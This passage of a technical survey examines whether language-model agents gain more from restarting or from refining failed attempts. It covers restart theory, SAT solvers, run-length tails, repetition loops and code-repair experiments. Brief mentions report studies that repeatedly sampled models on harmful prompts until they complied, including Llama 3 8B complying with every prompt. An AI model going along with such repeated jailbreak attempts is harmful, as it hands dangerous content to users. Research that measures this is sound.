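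Kautz and colleagues also derived a rule for runs that look unpromising after an initial period of observation. The rule divides the expected extra steps of continuing by the chance that the run finishes in them. If the result exceeds the expected total steps for a search that drops such runs, however long the extension, the program should drop the run at once. Suppose an unpromising run has a 10 percent chance of finishing, spread evenly over the next 50 steps, and no chance after that. Continuing for those 50 steps takes about 475 steps per success, so dropping the run is better if a search that drops such runs takes 300 steps on average.

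### What satisfiability solvers keep

A satisfiability solver searches for true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula, or proves that none exist. Most successful solvers now restart very often but keep much of the information from earlier runs. When a solver's choices lead to a contradiction, it identifies which choices were responsible and adds a condition to the formula, called a learned clause, that excludes that combination from then on. For example, if x and y can't both be true, the solver adds a clause that rules out setting both to true.

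At a restart, the solver drops its current choices and the order in which it made them. It keeps the learned clauses and the weights that rank variables by how often they took part in recent contradictions. Many solvers also keep the last value of each variable and try it first the next time. Haim and Heule (2014) point out in *Towards Ultra Rapid Restarts* that a solver that does this hardly moves when it restarts. It soon returns to similar values, but it chooses the variables in a new order, based on what it has learned since the run began. In the terms used for agents, these are warm restarts.

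The clauses are safe to keep because they follow logically from the original formula, so they remain true whatever the solver tries next. Keeping them also removes the main drawback of restarting, just as a list of the boxes already opened would in the search through 100 boxes. A solver that learns clauses can therefore prove that a formula has no solution even if it restarts constantly. Without such records, a search that restarts without limit may never prove this, according to *Restarts*, a page in the manual for Choco-solver, a program for similar problems. The weights and saved values have no such logical guarantee and only influence where the solver looks first.

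Early solvers with restarts ran for hundreds or thousands of contradictions at a time (550 in BerkMin, 700 in zChaff and 16,000 in Siege). Haim and Heule modified the solver MiniSAT to save its variables' values and ran it on industrial problems, using the universal sequence with 12 different units. It solved the most problems with a unit of about 6 or 8 contradictions. Every version solved more than the original MiniSAT, but the original neither saved values nor used this schedule, so restarts alone may not explain the difference. Very short runs also have a drawback, because the solver has to work out the consequences of its choices again after each restart. With a unit of 1, it encountered far fewer contradictions than with a unit of 512, yet it solved about as many problems.

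Haim and Walsh (2009) note in *Restart Strategy Selection using Machine Learning Techniques* that the guarantees for the universal sequence don't carry over directly to these solvers. Each run starts with more clauses than the one before, so the runs are neither independent nor identically distributed. Frequent restarts may help because they let the solver apply what it has learned to its earliest choices, a benefit that doesn't depend on heavy tails. An agent's warm restart could help in the same way, but an agent's notes are less certain than learned clauses. A false note about the cause of a bug can mislead every later attempt.

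### Assumptions to test on language models

Restarts can also help a search guided by a neural network. Feng, Gomes and Selman (2022), in *Left Heavy Tails and the Effectiveness of the Policy and Value Networks*, studied a program that solves Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes through a maze, with a network that rates the possible moves. The search was deterministic, so a restart would have repeated the same run. They made the runs differ by switching off network units at random, each with a probability of 30 percent, and found that restarts then improved the search. A language model already varies through sampling, but the classical results also depend on four assumptions that its attempts may not satisfy:

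- Attempts are independent and come from one distribution. Of the options after a failure, only cold restarts can meet this condition, and even then a distribution pooled over many tasks may describe none of them.
- Every task is solved eventually, and the program recognises success without error. An agent may lack a skill or a piece of information that no number of attempts will supply. If the checker sometimes accepts wrong answers, each new attempt is another chance for it to do so.
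- Restarting costs almost nothing. More than half of the runs in the universal sequence have the shortest cutoff, and an agent that needs 20 steps to read a repository can achieve nothing in runs of 10.
- A failed attempt contains nothing worth keeping. In fact the agent may have found the right file, or ruled out a plausible diagnosis, before it failed.

### The highest chance of success within a budget

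If some tasks are never solved, the expected time to solve them all is infinite under every schedule and can't show which schedule is best. A more useful aim is the highest chance of success within the budget B. With a fixed cutoff c that divides B evenly, that chance is

1 − (1 − P(T ≤ c))^(B/c).

The cutoff with the lowest expected time may not give the highest chance of success within a fixed budget. Suppose a run takes 10 steps with probability 0.2, takes 60 steps with probability 0.7, and otherwise never finishes. The expected total is 50 steps with a cutoff of 10 and about 56 with a cutoff of 60, so the shorter cutoff is faster on average. With a budget of 60 steps, however, six short runs succeed with probability 0.74 and one long run with probability 0.90. If the budget is only 50 steps, the long run can succeed only by finishing in 10 steps, so its chance drops to 0.20, while five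 short runs still have a chance of 0.67. The best cutoff therefore depends on the budget as well as the distribution of run times. Wu and van Beek similarly note that the optimality result for the universal sequence doesn't hold under a deadline.

Hopeless tasks lower the chance of success under every schedule, but they don't change which schedule is best for the solvable tasks. They matter more when several tasks share a budget. Suppose a quarter of tasks are hopeless and each attempt at any other task has a 50 percent chance of success. The first attempt at a new task then has a 37.5 percent chance of success. After three failures on a task, the chance that it is hopeless has risen from 25 to 73 percent, and a fourth attempt has only a 14 percent chance of success. If an attempt at either task would use the same amount of the budget, the next attempt should go to a new task.

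## Measurements: do language-model attempts have heavy tails?

Restarting saves time when the chance of finishing falls as a run on one fixed task goes on, which restart theory calls a falling hazard. Published success rates for language models often fall with the number of attempts or the length of the task, but most of these figures pool many tasks. Pooling produces the same fall even when nothing changes on any single task, so the pooled figures don't by themselves show a falling hazard.

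### How mixed difficulty imitates a falling hazard

Suppose an agent succeeds with probability 0.9 per attempt on half of its tasks and 0.05 on the other half. The first attempt at a randomly chosen task succeeds with probability 0.475. Most failures come from the hard tasks, so after one failure the chance that the task is an easy one drops from 0.5 to

0.5 × 0.1 / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 0.095.

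The next attempt then succeeds with probability 0.095 × 0.9 + 0.905 × 0.05, or about 0.13.

| Failures so far | Chance that the task is easy | Chance that the next attempt succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.475 |
| 1 | 0.095 | 0.13 |
| 2 | 0.011 | 0.06 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0.05 |

No task's chance has changed. The easy tasks have dropped out, and the hard ones are as hard as they were at the start.

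Run lengths are ambiguous in the same way when each task is run only once. As in Kautz and colleagues' example of runs that take 10 or 100 steps, a long run could mean that the task is hard, so restarting won't help, or that the attempt was unlucky and restarting will.

Agents' tasks differ widely in difficulty. Srinivasan and colleagues measured how strongly outcomes cluster by task and found values of 0.71 to 0.82 in four agent settings. A value of 1 would mean that all attempts at a task have the same outcome. Shen and colleagues ran 150 tasks eight times each, and 105 were solved either every time or never.

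### The power law in repeated sampling

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown and colleagues (2024) had language models make many independent attempts at mathematics and programming problems. They found that the negative logarithm of the average success rate after k attempts fell roughly as a power law, a·k^(−b). Hughes and colleagues found the same pattern that year for repeated attempts to make models answer harmful requests.

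This was puzzling, because on any one problem the chance that all k attempts fail is (1 − p)^k, which falls exponentially. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, traced the power law to differences between problems. Let f(p) be the density of single-attempt success probabilities across the problems. The share still unsolved after k attempts is

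F(k) = ∫₀¹ (1 − p)^k f(p) dp.

When k is large, only problems with a very small p contribute, and for those (1 − p)^k is close to e^(−kp). If f(p) is close to C·p^(b−1) near zero, then

F(k) ≈ C ∫₀^∞ p^(b−1) e^(−kp) dp = C·Γ(b)·k^(−b),

where Γ(b), the gamma function, is a constant for a given b. The average success rate is 1 − F(k), and its negative logarithm is close to F(k) once F(k) is small, which gives the power law that Brown and colleagues observed.

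For example, if the success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, F(k) is exactly 1/(k + 1). The pooled chance that the next attempt succeeds starts at 1/2 and falls to 1/3 after one failure and 1/10 after eight. In general it is about b/k, the same form as the falling hazard of a power-law run time, but here it falls because the problems still unsolved tend to be the harder ones.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation on weak models attempting 128 mathematics problems and on stronger models given 159 harmful prompts. Independent attempts already imply that the failure rate on each problem falls exponentially, so the test was whether enough problems had very low success probabilities. In most cases they did. The exception was Llama 3 8B, which complied at least once with every harmful prompt within the sampling budget. Its failure rate fell faster than any power law,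 as the explanation predicts. They also proved the converse, that under mild conditions such a power law can arise only if the density of success probabilities has this form near zero.

These attempts were all cold restarts. The power law therefore helps predict what another thousand attempts would achieve, but it can't show whether any of these attempts should have stopped sooner.

### Success against task length

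A second group of results relates success to task length. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures length by how long a task takes people. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), it estimated each agent's 50 percent time horizon, the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best agent it tested, had a horizon of 59 minutes.

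Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute that a person would need for the task. Its success rate on a task of length t is then

S(t) = 2^(−t/h),

where h is the 50 percent horizon, which Ord calls a half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate. A task would behave this way if it consisted of many subtasks in a row, each with its own chance of failure, and the agent couldn't recover from failing one. The model predicts that Claude 3.7 Sonnet would succeed 80 percent of the time on tasks of 19 minutes, and METR's estimate was 15. For 99 percent reliability, the predicted length is under a minute.

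In a February 2026 post, *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord withdrew the constant-hazard model. A reanalysis of METR's data that fitted Weibull curves had found shape parameters below 1 for every agent, which means the hazard declines over time. The values were typically around 0.6 for agents, and 0.37 for people. METR's horizons also suggest a declining hazard. With a constant hazard, the 80 percent horizon would be 3.1 times shorter than the 50 percent horizon. METR found it to be 4 to 6 times shorter, which corresponds to a shape parameter between about 0.8 and 0.6.

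But Ord had already raised an objection to this reading in a footnote to the 2025 paper. Some tasks may be harder per minute than others, and averaging their exponential curves would make the overall hazard appear to decline even if it were constant on every task.

Even a real decline in Ord's hazard would not be a reason to restart, because that hazard is the chance of failing and the restart condition concerns the chance of finishing. If failure becomes less likely as a run goes on, a run that is still sound has better prospects than a new one. Suppose an agent with a half-life of 60 minutes is halfway through a 60-minute task. If it has made no fatal mistake, its chance of success is 0.71, compared with 0.5 for a fresh attempt. If it can't tell whether it has made one, its chance is 0.71 × 0.71, or about 0.5, the same as for a fresh attempt, which would also have to repeat the first half.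 So under this model an agent gains by restarting only if it has evidence that the current attempt has gone wrong.

The horizontal axis is also different because it shows human minutes, and an agent may spend most of its steps on something that takes a person one minute. Each point on the curve comes from different tasks, so the curve doesn't follow any run from beginning to end.

### Two runs at the same task

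Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, worked out how little such a curve reveals and what repeated runs can add. Zhao gives each task a difficulty factor Z and assumes that an agent succeeds on a task of human length t with probability

exp(−Z·(t/s)^κ).

Here s sets the scale, and κ is the Weibull shape parameter within a task (written κ because k now counts attempts). Averaging over Z flattens the curve, so a shape of 0.6 in the pooled data is compatible with any κ of 0.6 or more, including values that give a constant or rising hazard. When Zhao simulated tasks with a constant hazard but very different difficulties, the pooled fit gave a shape of 0.53.

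Two runs at the same task both succeed with probability exp(−2Z·(t/s)^κ), which is also the probability of one success on an equally difficult task 2^(1/κ) times as long. This length factor is 2 with a constant hazard, more than 2 with a falling hazard (4 if κ is 0.5), and less than 2 with a rising hazard.

Zhao applied this to two public releases of METR's data, one with 170 tasks and 41,629 runs and one with 228 tasks and 24,008 runs. No model showed a clear sign of a falling hazard in any of the main analyses. For the median frontier model, the factor was about 1.3 in the older release and 1.4 in the newer one, which suggests a rising hazard. In the older release, the 95 percent interval lay on the rising side for all five frontier models, even when Zhao compared only runs from different batches. In the newer release, the same was true for three of the five models with enough runs from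 different batches. It was true for none of the ten models when Zhao kept only the tasks on which people had been timed.

The evidence for a rising hazard is therefore fragile. Runs that fail together for a shared reason, such as a broken server, would produce the same pattern, and comparing different batches only partly guards against this. The method also assumes that long tasks vary in difficulty as much as short ones, and that a long task starts out like a short one. If difficulty for the agent grows faster than the time people need, κ would come out above 1 even if the hazard stayed constant during a run. Zhao suggests testing this by running agents on the same task at several lengths.

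None of this measures how the chance of success changes as a run proceeds. *When Does Longer Reasoning Help?* (Hasan, Jain and Samin, 2026) comes closer, using olympiad mathematics problems. Each further block of 200,000 tokens gave the GPT models a roughly constant chance of success, but Claude Opus 4.8 did not follow this pattern.

### How much run lengths vary

The most direct evidence would be the distribution of run lengths on a single task. The largest samples come from research on serving chat models efficiently. *Scheduling LLM Inference with Uncertainty-Aware Output Length Predictions* (2026) reports the lengths of 100 responses to each of 1,000 chat prompts. On average, the 90th percentile was 4.6 times the median and the 99th was 10.8 times, compared with 3.3 and 6.6 times for an exponential distribution. The exponential passed a standard test of fit for only 11 percent of prompts,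 the lognormal for 60 percent, and the log-t, whose tail is so heavy that its mean is infinite, for 93 percent.

The proposed explanation for these tails uses the same integral as repeated sampling. Each response has its own chance p of stopping at each token, and p varies between responses. If the density of p near zero is c·p^(α−1), the chance that a response exceeds n tokens is about c·Γ(α)·n^(−α). The model's early choices largely determine p, for example by committing the model to a detailed explanation. In Schaeffer and colleagues' derivation, p is fixed for each problem, but here a second response to the same prompt gets a new p, so restarting would avoid the tail.

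However, these times measure how long the model takes to stop, and a chat response that stops early may be worse. Chat prompts also have no checker, so it is unknown how long a model needs to produce a good answer. And 100 responses include, on average, only one from the slowest 1 percent, so the far tail is extrapolated from the fitted curve.

Lengths vary less on tasks with definite answers. *Robust Length Prediction* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) sampled 16 responses per prompt from two small models. The Qwen model's responses to mathematics problems typically differed from the median length by about 12 percent. On six prompts chosen to illustrate heavy tails, the longest response was 2 to 4 times the median length. This is weak evidence of heavy tails, because the longest of 16 draws from an exponential distribution, which is not heavy-tailed, averages almost 5 times the median.

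Coding agents' runs also vary far less in cost than chat responses do in length. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026), agents attempted each problem four times, and the most expensive run generally cost about twice as much as the cheapest. *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026) reports ten runs per task, and the most expensive typically used 2.5 times as many input tokens as the cheapest. Input tokens probably exaggerate the difference in steps, since the model rereads its growing context at every step. If the costs were lognormal, both ratios would imply a σ of roughly 0.3, far below the 0.8 at which Lorenz found that restarts begin to help more than marginally. *TokenCast* (2026) also found a wide spread when GPT-5.4 repeated 48 tasks 8 or 16 times, but doesn't fit a tail to it.

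Shen and colleagues' runs don't look heavy-tailed either. The mean length was 61 steps and the median 58, even though the figures pool 150 tasks. Lorenz's rule of thumb requires a median below half the mean. But a 100-step limit cut off 8 percent of the runs, and nobody knows whether those would have finished soon afterward or never.

These samples are too small to rule out a rare, very long run. Gomes and colleagues made 10,000 runs on one Latin square, and 0.5 percent were extremely slow, so a sample of ten would have had only a 5 percent chance of including a slow run. The samples also mix successful and failed runs. No published dataset appears to record how many steps or tokens each success took over hundreds of attempts by one agent at one task with a generous limit, so whether agents' times to success have heavy tails remains unknown.

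### Repetition loops

The likeliest source of a true heavy tail is a model that repeats the same text without end. Chen and Wang (2026), in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, analysed when a model can escape from such a loop. Let Q_j be the probability that the model completes repetition j, given that it has completed all the earlier ones. The chance that the loop survives m further repetitions after the first n is

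Q_(n+1) × Q_(n+2) × ... × Q_(n+m).

Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) note in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* that a model's confidence in continuing a repetition grows as it repeats. If the chance of escape at repetition j, 1 − Q_j, falls as c/j, the chance that a loop survives to repetition m falls as m^(−c), which is a power law. If every Q_j were 0.99 instead, survival would fall exponentially, and about 37 percent of loops would last another 100 repetitions.

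The software that picks the tokens can make it impossible to leave a repetition loop. A common setting, top-p 0.9, keeps only the most likely tokens, just enough to reach a total probability of 0.9. Once the repeating token alone has a probability of 0.9 or more, it is the only candidate. If this holds for every token in the loop and continues to hold, the hazard is zero and the run never ends. Chen and Wang repeated sentences and other short texts up to 200 times in the input of 11 small open models. With top-p 0.9, between 71 and 100 percent of these texts were locked throughout the last ten repetitions, compared with none without that setting.

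Loops also arise in ordinary use. With default settings, one 4-billion-parameter model looped in 21 percent of generations when prompted for structured output such as lists or records, and an 8-billion-parameter model looped in 16 percent. For prose, the figures were 0 and 7 percent. If 16 percent of runs never end, the mean run time without restarts is infinite. With restarts, an agent would need about 1.2 attempts on average to get one without a loop. However, a program that detects repeated text could stop a loop long before a general time limit would.

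A restart is less useful if the task causes the loop. Pipis and colleagues gave competition mathematics problems to open reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering. At temperature 0, one 1.5-billion-parameter model looped on 51 percent of the hardest problems and 13 percent of the easiest. Restarting at that temperature would mostly reproduce the same text, so a restart needs more randomness. Looping largely disappeared at higher temperatures.

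Some loops repeat a mistake in different words. In one of Pipis and colleagues' examples, a model several times began its analysis again, made the same error and reached the same contradiction. This resembles the backtracking programs in Jia and Moore's proof, which keep failing at the same triangle. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) counted how often models returned to a line of reasoning they had already found to be wrong. With ordinary sampling, this happened in 48 percent of the failed attempts by a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 38 percent of those by a 7-billion-parameter one. Because these counts cover only failures, they don't show whether a fresh attempt at the same problem would have avoided the loop. Larger models loop less in both studies, but comparable counts are missing for the much larger models behind current agents.

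## Controlled experiments: repairing a failed answer or asking again

Even if agents' attempts have no heavy tail, a cold restart could still beat refining because it removes the failed attempt from the context. Controlled experiments test this by varying what a model reads before each retry, while keeping the task the same and the number of attempts similar. Most use short programming problems, where a test suite checks each answer and a new attempt takes a few hundred tokens.

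### Early results and the missing control

Two papers from 2023 argued for refinement. In *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023), each model wrote an answer, then criticised and rewrote it up to four times, with all earlier answers and criticisms in the context. Across seven tasks, the final answers scored about 20 percentage points higher on average than answers written in one step. In mathematics, however, the gains were 0.2 points at most. The models often missed their mathematical mistakes, and ChatGPT found nothing wrong with its answers in 94 percent of cases.

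In *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023), a model tested its program, wrote a short reflection on any failure and tried again. GPT-4 scored 91 percent this way on HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems, compared with 80 percent for a single attempt.

The right control for testing feedback is a cold restart with the same budget. If the control is a single attempt, the measured benefit of feedback includes the benefit of trying again. For example, a model that solves a problem with probability 0.3 has a 0.51 chance of solving it at least once in two independent attempts, so even useless feedback before the second attempt would seem to add 21 percentage points.

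Both papers included some controls of this kind. Madaan and colleagues found that people preferred ChatGPT's refined answers even when comparing them with four independent ones, but that test measured preference, not correctness. Shinn and colleagues tested agents on 134 household tasks in a text game. After a failure, the program reset the game and started a new attempt with up to three past reflections in the context, which makes this a warm restart. These agents solved 130 tasks within 12 trials, while agents that restarted without reflections stopped improving after six or seven trials. On a set of questions about Wikipedia articles, retries without reflections solved none of the questions that the first attempt had missed. Extra attempts alone therefore don't explain the gain in these two experiments.

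For programming, *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (Olausson, Inala and colleagues, 2023) supplied the missing control by counting each repair as one program and comparing the total with the same number of independent programs. On APPS, a set of harder coding problems, GPT-4 solved 5% more problems by writing ten programs and repairing each failure once than by writing 20 independent programs. With two programs and ten repairs of each, it solved 3% fewer than with 22 independent programs. The paper suggests that a larger set of first programs is more likely to include one that is nearly right. Anchoring would produce the same pattern, since ten repairs of one bad program may all keep its approach.

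They also found that repair depends heavily on the diagnosis. Experienced programmers wrote explanations for 40 of GPT-4's failed programs. GPT-4's repairs passed 52.6 percent of the time with these explanations, compared with 33.3 percent with its own. GPT-4's explanations were plainly inaccurate in 32 of 80 cases, compared with 7 of 80 for the programmers' explanations.

### Four ways to retry

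When a model retries a failed program, it usually sees both the program and the error message, which indicates why the attempt failed. *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (Verma, 2026) separated the effects of seeing each. The experiment used MBPP+, a set of 378 short Python problems with extensive tests, and three sizes of the coding model Qwen2.5-Coder. Each model attempted every problem once at temperature 0, then had up to eight retries at temperature 0.8 on the problems it had failed.

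Verma compared four kinds of retry. The first was a cold restart. In the second, the placebo condition, the model also read its failed program and a notice that the program was wrong. The third, the feedback condition, added the failing input, the expected output and the actual output. In the fourth, the reflection condition, the model had the same feedback and had to diagnose the failure in writing before rewriting the program. The table gives the share of problems solved after eight retries, with output tokens in brackets.

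| Condition | 1.5 billion parameters | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| First attempt only | 56.6% | 59.8% | 70.9% |
| Cold restart | 74.9% (63,000) | 77.8% (76,000) | 82.0% (49,000) |
| Placebo | 68.8% (90,000) | 70.9% (89,000) | 80.2% (59,000) |
| Feedback | 68.8% (129,000) | 73.5% (84,000) | 81.0% (55,000) |
| Reflection | 68.8% (345,000) | 74.3% (284,000) | 82.8% (122,000) |

For the smallest model, retrying with feedback scored 12.2 points higher than a single attempt but 6.1 points lower than cold restarts with the same number of retries. Cold restarts also used the fewest tokens at every model size. At 7 billion parameters, reflection scored 0.8 points higher than cold restarts, a difference that could easily be chance, and used 2.5 times as many tokens.

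The loss comes from seeing the failed program. The placebo gave the model no useful information beyond the fact of failure, yet it lowered the two smaller models' scores by 6.1 and 6.9 points, both statistically significant. Adding the test output to the placebo changed the score by 0, 2.6 and 0.8 points, none significant. Extra retries soon stopped helping in every condition, and about half of the attainable gain came by the second retry.

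Verma attributes the loss to anchoring. When the context included the failed program, 33 to 68 percent of retries produced a near-identical program, compared with 2 to 14 percent of cold restarts. Reflection cut the share of near-identical retries by roughly a third, and it scored at least as well as the placebo and feedback at every size.

The longer context alone doesn't explain why small models do worse. When Verma put two of the model's own correct solutions to other problems before the task, the score didn't change significantly. But because those programs were correct, the test doesn't show whether someone else's failed program would do as much harm as the model's own.

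Verma repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-Coder, a model from another laboratory, and with an uncompressed version of the smallest Qwen model. Across the six configurations, the loss from the placebo shrank as first attempts improved, with a correlation of 0.96. Verma's explanation is that a better model's failed program is a better starting point. But part of the trend arises because a better model fails fewer problems, so the placebo affects fewer retries. The last column below corrects for this by dividing the loss by the share of problems that the first attempt failed.

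| Model | First attempts that pass | Loss from the placebo | Loss per 100 failed first attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 1.3B | 20.1% | 13.8 points | 17 |
| Qwen 1.5B, uncompressed | 56.1% | 7.9 points | 18 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 56.6% | 6.1 points | 14 |
| Qwen 3B | 59.8% | 6.9 points | 17 |
| DeepSeek 6.7B | 60.8% | 4.5 points | 11 |
| Qwen 7B | 70.9% | 1.9 points | 7 |

After the correction, the four smallest configurations lose about the same amount, although their first attempts range from 20 to 60 percent correct. Only the two largest models lose clearly less, so the evidence that anchoring does less harm as models improve comes mainly from those two.

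### Rewriting only the suspect lines

Perhaps test output would be more useful if it showed the model where the fault was. Jha (2026), in *Does Fault Localization Beat a Fresh Attempt?*, tested this on larger models, with 24 to 32 billion parameters. A program scored each line of a failed solution by how closely running that line was associated with failing a test:

s = n_f / √(N_f·(n_f + n_p)).

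Here N_f is the number of failing tests, and n_f and n_p are the numbers of failing and passing tests that run the line. Suppose two tests fail and eight pass. A line that only the two failing tests run scores 2/√(2 × 2) = 1, and a line that all ten tests run scores 2/√(2 × 10), or about 0.45.

The model then removed the highest-scoring lines and wrote replacements, leaving the rest of the program unchanged. Jha compared this with two controls: writing a completely new program, and replacing the same number of lines elsewhere in the failed one. The second control shows whether the location matters or whether any small edit would do. The main analysis covers 177 failed programs from three models, with 16 attempts of each kind per program.

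| Kind of attempt | Attempts that succeed | Attempts that leave the program unchanged | Different programs per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| New program | 10.1% | 10.2% | 0.83 |
| Suspect lines replaced | 4.3% | 48.9% | 0.23 |
| Other lines replaced | 1.1% | 41.4% | 0.31 |

Writing a new program solved 40 tasks that replacing the suspect lines did not, while replacing those lines solved only 3 that a new program did not. The advantage of new programs was statistically significant for two Qwen models. The gap was even larger in a separate test on Mistral-Small-24B, where new programs succeeded in 11.9 percent of attempts and line replacements in 0.6 percent. With Gemma 4, replacing lines did slightly better, but the difference was inconclusive. Replacing suspect lines worked better than replacing other lines when Jha pooled the three models, but the difference was not conclusive for any single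 model.

In nearly half of the attempts, the model put back exactly the lines it had just removed. The surrounding code seems to anchor the model even when the faulty lines are gone. Repetition explains only part of the advantage of new programs, though. Among attempts that changed the program, new programs still succeeded more often than edits (11.3 versus 8.5 percent). When Jha widened the typical edit from one line to five, exact repetition became rare, but new programs still succeeded more often.

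A small edit uses about 22 tokens, compared with 371 for a new program. Sixteen edits together solved 6.8 percent of the tasks, while a single new program solved 10.1 percent for about the same number of tokens. Editing was better only when the budget was too small for one new program.

These results don't cover refining in general, because the models couldn't see error messages or change the rest of the program, as an agent refining its work can. The comparison also relied on extra tests that a working agent wouldn't have. The ordinary tests located a fault in only 9 percent of 488 failed programs, mostly because the programs passed every test the agent could see. A repair loop would therefore often have no failing test to work from.

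### Where refinement holds up

Stronger models repair many of their failures. *Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures*, a 2026 study of GPT-4, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, followed failed programs through up to ten repairs. More than half of the total improvement came from the first repair. Whether a program recovered depended mostly on the task. The models wrote five initial programs for each task, and a failed program was 36 times more likely to recover if at least one of the five had passed than if all had failed.

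Refinement worked largely on tasks that the model could also solve from scratch. A cold restart would therefore have recovered some of the same failures, which makes it hard to credit the repair itself. The study also found that, among programs that never recovered, about 38 percent stayed the same through all ten attempts when the model received only a critique, and about 49 percent when it received the full history. Providing the full history didn't raise the overall recovery rate, and it lowered the rate on the hardest problems by 7.5 points.

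Refinement beat sampling more directly in an experiment on database queries. Prokopiou, Aidinis and colleagues (2026), in *What Drives Recovery in Agentic Text-to-Cypher?*, had models turn questions into queries in Cypher, a language for graph databases. Their system runs each query, and if the database rejects it or returns nothing, a model corrects it using hints about the failure. For comparison, with the same budget of calls, they sampled three queries and kept the first one that returned anything. The scores below measure, from 0 to 1, how much the returned text overlaps with the reference result.

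| Method | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| One query | 0.418 | 0.527 |
| First non-empty result of three | 0.373 | 0.467 |
| Correction after a failure | 0.438 | 0.542 |

The sampling method had two disadvantages. It accepted any non-empty result, right or wrong, so it used the first sample for 79 to 91 percent of the questions. It also sampled at temperature 0.7, while the other two methods ran at temperature 0. For most questions, it was therefore a single query with more randomness, which explains how it could do worse than one query. Prokopiou and colleagues acknowledge both problems. They also did not test retrying without feedback after a detected failure, which would have been the closest match to Verma's cold restart.

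Their results suggest that an error message is useful when it identifies a mistake the model might easily repeat. One query called YEAR(), a function that Cypher doesn't have, and the correction replaced only that expression. A new query could well have included the same call, since the model seems to treat YEAR() as a valid function. Elaborating on the message made little difference, as the database's own error text led to an exact match on 19.9 percent of the 1,917 queries that needed correction, and model-written hints did so on 20.9 percent.

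Refinement can also work when the first answer is merely incomplete. In *Another Turn, Better Output?*, Javaji, Gauri and Zhu (2025) gave Llama 3.1 8B hard competition mathematics problems and then asked it 11 times to elaborate on its steps. The share of correct answers rose from about 7 percent on the first turn to about 82 percent on the last. Retrying could not produce so large a gain, because twelve independent attempts with an average success rate of 7 percent could solve at most 58 percent of the problems. But 82 percent is surprisingly high for a small model on such problems, and another language model graded the answers. Repeatedly asking models to improve working code gave much worse results. When asked to make the code faster, Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 90 percent correct to almost zero by the fourth turn. The model saw only its previous output and not the original task, so it had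 little information about the requirements.

Agents that go back to an earlier point may combine the benefits of repairing and starting again. Jha cites an experiment by Luan and colleagues (2026) on 536 failed runs of multi-agent systems. They replayed each run up to a chosen point, intervened there in response to the visible symptoms, and let the agents continue. This repaired 20 percent of the failures, compared with 7 percent for running again without guidance. The intervention kept the run up to the chosen point and removed the rest, so its success is compatible with anchoring.

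### How far the small-model results carry over

Models tend to repeat a failed program when they see it, and this seems to hold across many models. It appears in models from 1.3 to 32 billion parameters, and also in GPT-4, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The evidence that cold restarts solve more problems than refining is much weaker for strong models. The difference Verma found had almost disappeared at 7 billion parameters, and GPT-4 gained slightly from one repair per program in Olausson and colleagues' experiment.

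Stronger models may also make better use of feedback. *Unlocking LLM Code Correction with Iterative Feedback Loops* (2026) found that the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini improved steadily over successive repairs, while non-reasoning models soon stopped improving. The models usually fixed syntax errors and crashes quickly, but not faults in the underlying algorithm. *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (Arimbur, 2026) found that repair helped all seven models tested, including Gemini 2.5 Pro. Both papers measured improvement over the first attempt, so neither shows how much restarting from scratch would have helped.

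The tasks also differ in how much a restart loses. In these experiments a cold restart discards one short function, while a coding agent that restarts may lose everything it has learned about a repository. Verma's advice to retry instead of patching therefore suits small models on short problems with good tests. It is only a hypothesis for current frontier agents, which can work for hours and submit repeatedly to a checker.

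### Why a failed attempt might do harm

Besides anchoring, a second proposed cause is that errors in the context make further errors more likely, even in new work. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) calls this self-conditioning. The paper tested models on long tasks in which each step depends only on the current state, so the model can safely forget earlier steps. Gemma 3 12B stayed accurate for longer when it saw only its most recent turns. The shorter window contained less text as well as fewer errors, so this result can't separate their effects. Asking models to check their own work did not fully remove self-conditioning.

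A third explanation is that models keep relying on early assumptions. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, gave 15 models the same tasks either all at once or in pieces over a conversation. Performance was 39 percent lower on average when the tasks came in pieces. The models tended to guess at missing details, propose a full solution too early and then rely on it even after more information arrived. A model repairing a failed answer has usually had the whole task from the start, so the experiment applies more directly to agents whose users add requirements along the way. For those agents, restarting with all the requirements together may avoid the early guess.

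The three causes need different remedies. If the model is anchored to an answer, removing that answer should help even if some notes remain. If errors in general cause the harm, the notes must be free of errors too. If the problem is a wrong assumption, the notes must not repeat it.

### A model of contaminated retries

Yang (2026), in *Why Retrying Fails*, turned the second explanation into a formula. An attempt consists of T steps and succeeds only if every step does. In a clean context each step fails with probability ε₀. After a failed attempt, the context still contains the failure, and each step of later attempts fails with a higher probability ε₁. The chances that a clean and a contaminated attempt succeed are

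p₀ = (1 − ε₀)^T and p₁ = (1 − ε₁)^T,

and the chance of at least one success in K attempts is

1 − (1 − p₀)·(1 − p₁)^(K−1).

If a task takes ten steps and each has a 5 percent error rate, an attempt succeeds with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60. If contamination from an earlier attempt doubles the error rate to 10 percent, a later attempt succeeds with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. The chance that at least one of two attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.40 × 0.40 = 84 percent if both are clean, and 1 − 0.40 × 0.65 = 74 percent if the second is contaminated. To reach 99 percent, an agent needs 6 clean attempts, or 10 if all but the first are contaminated.

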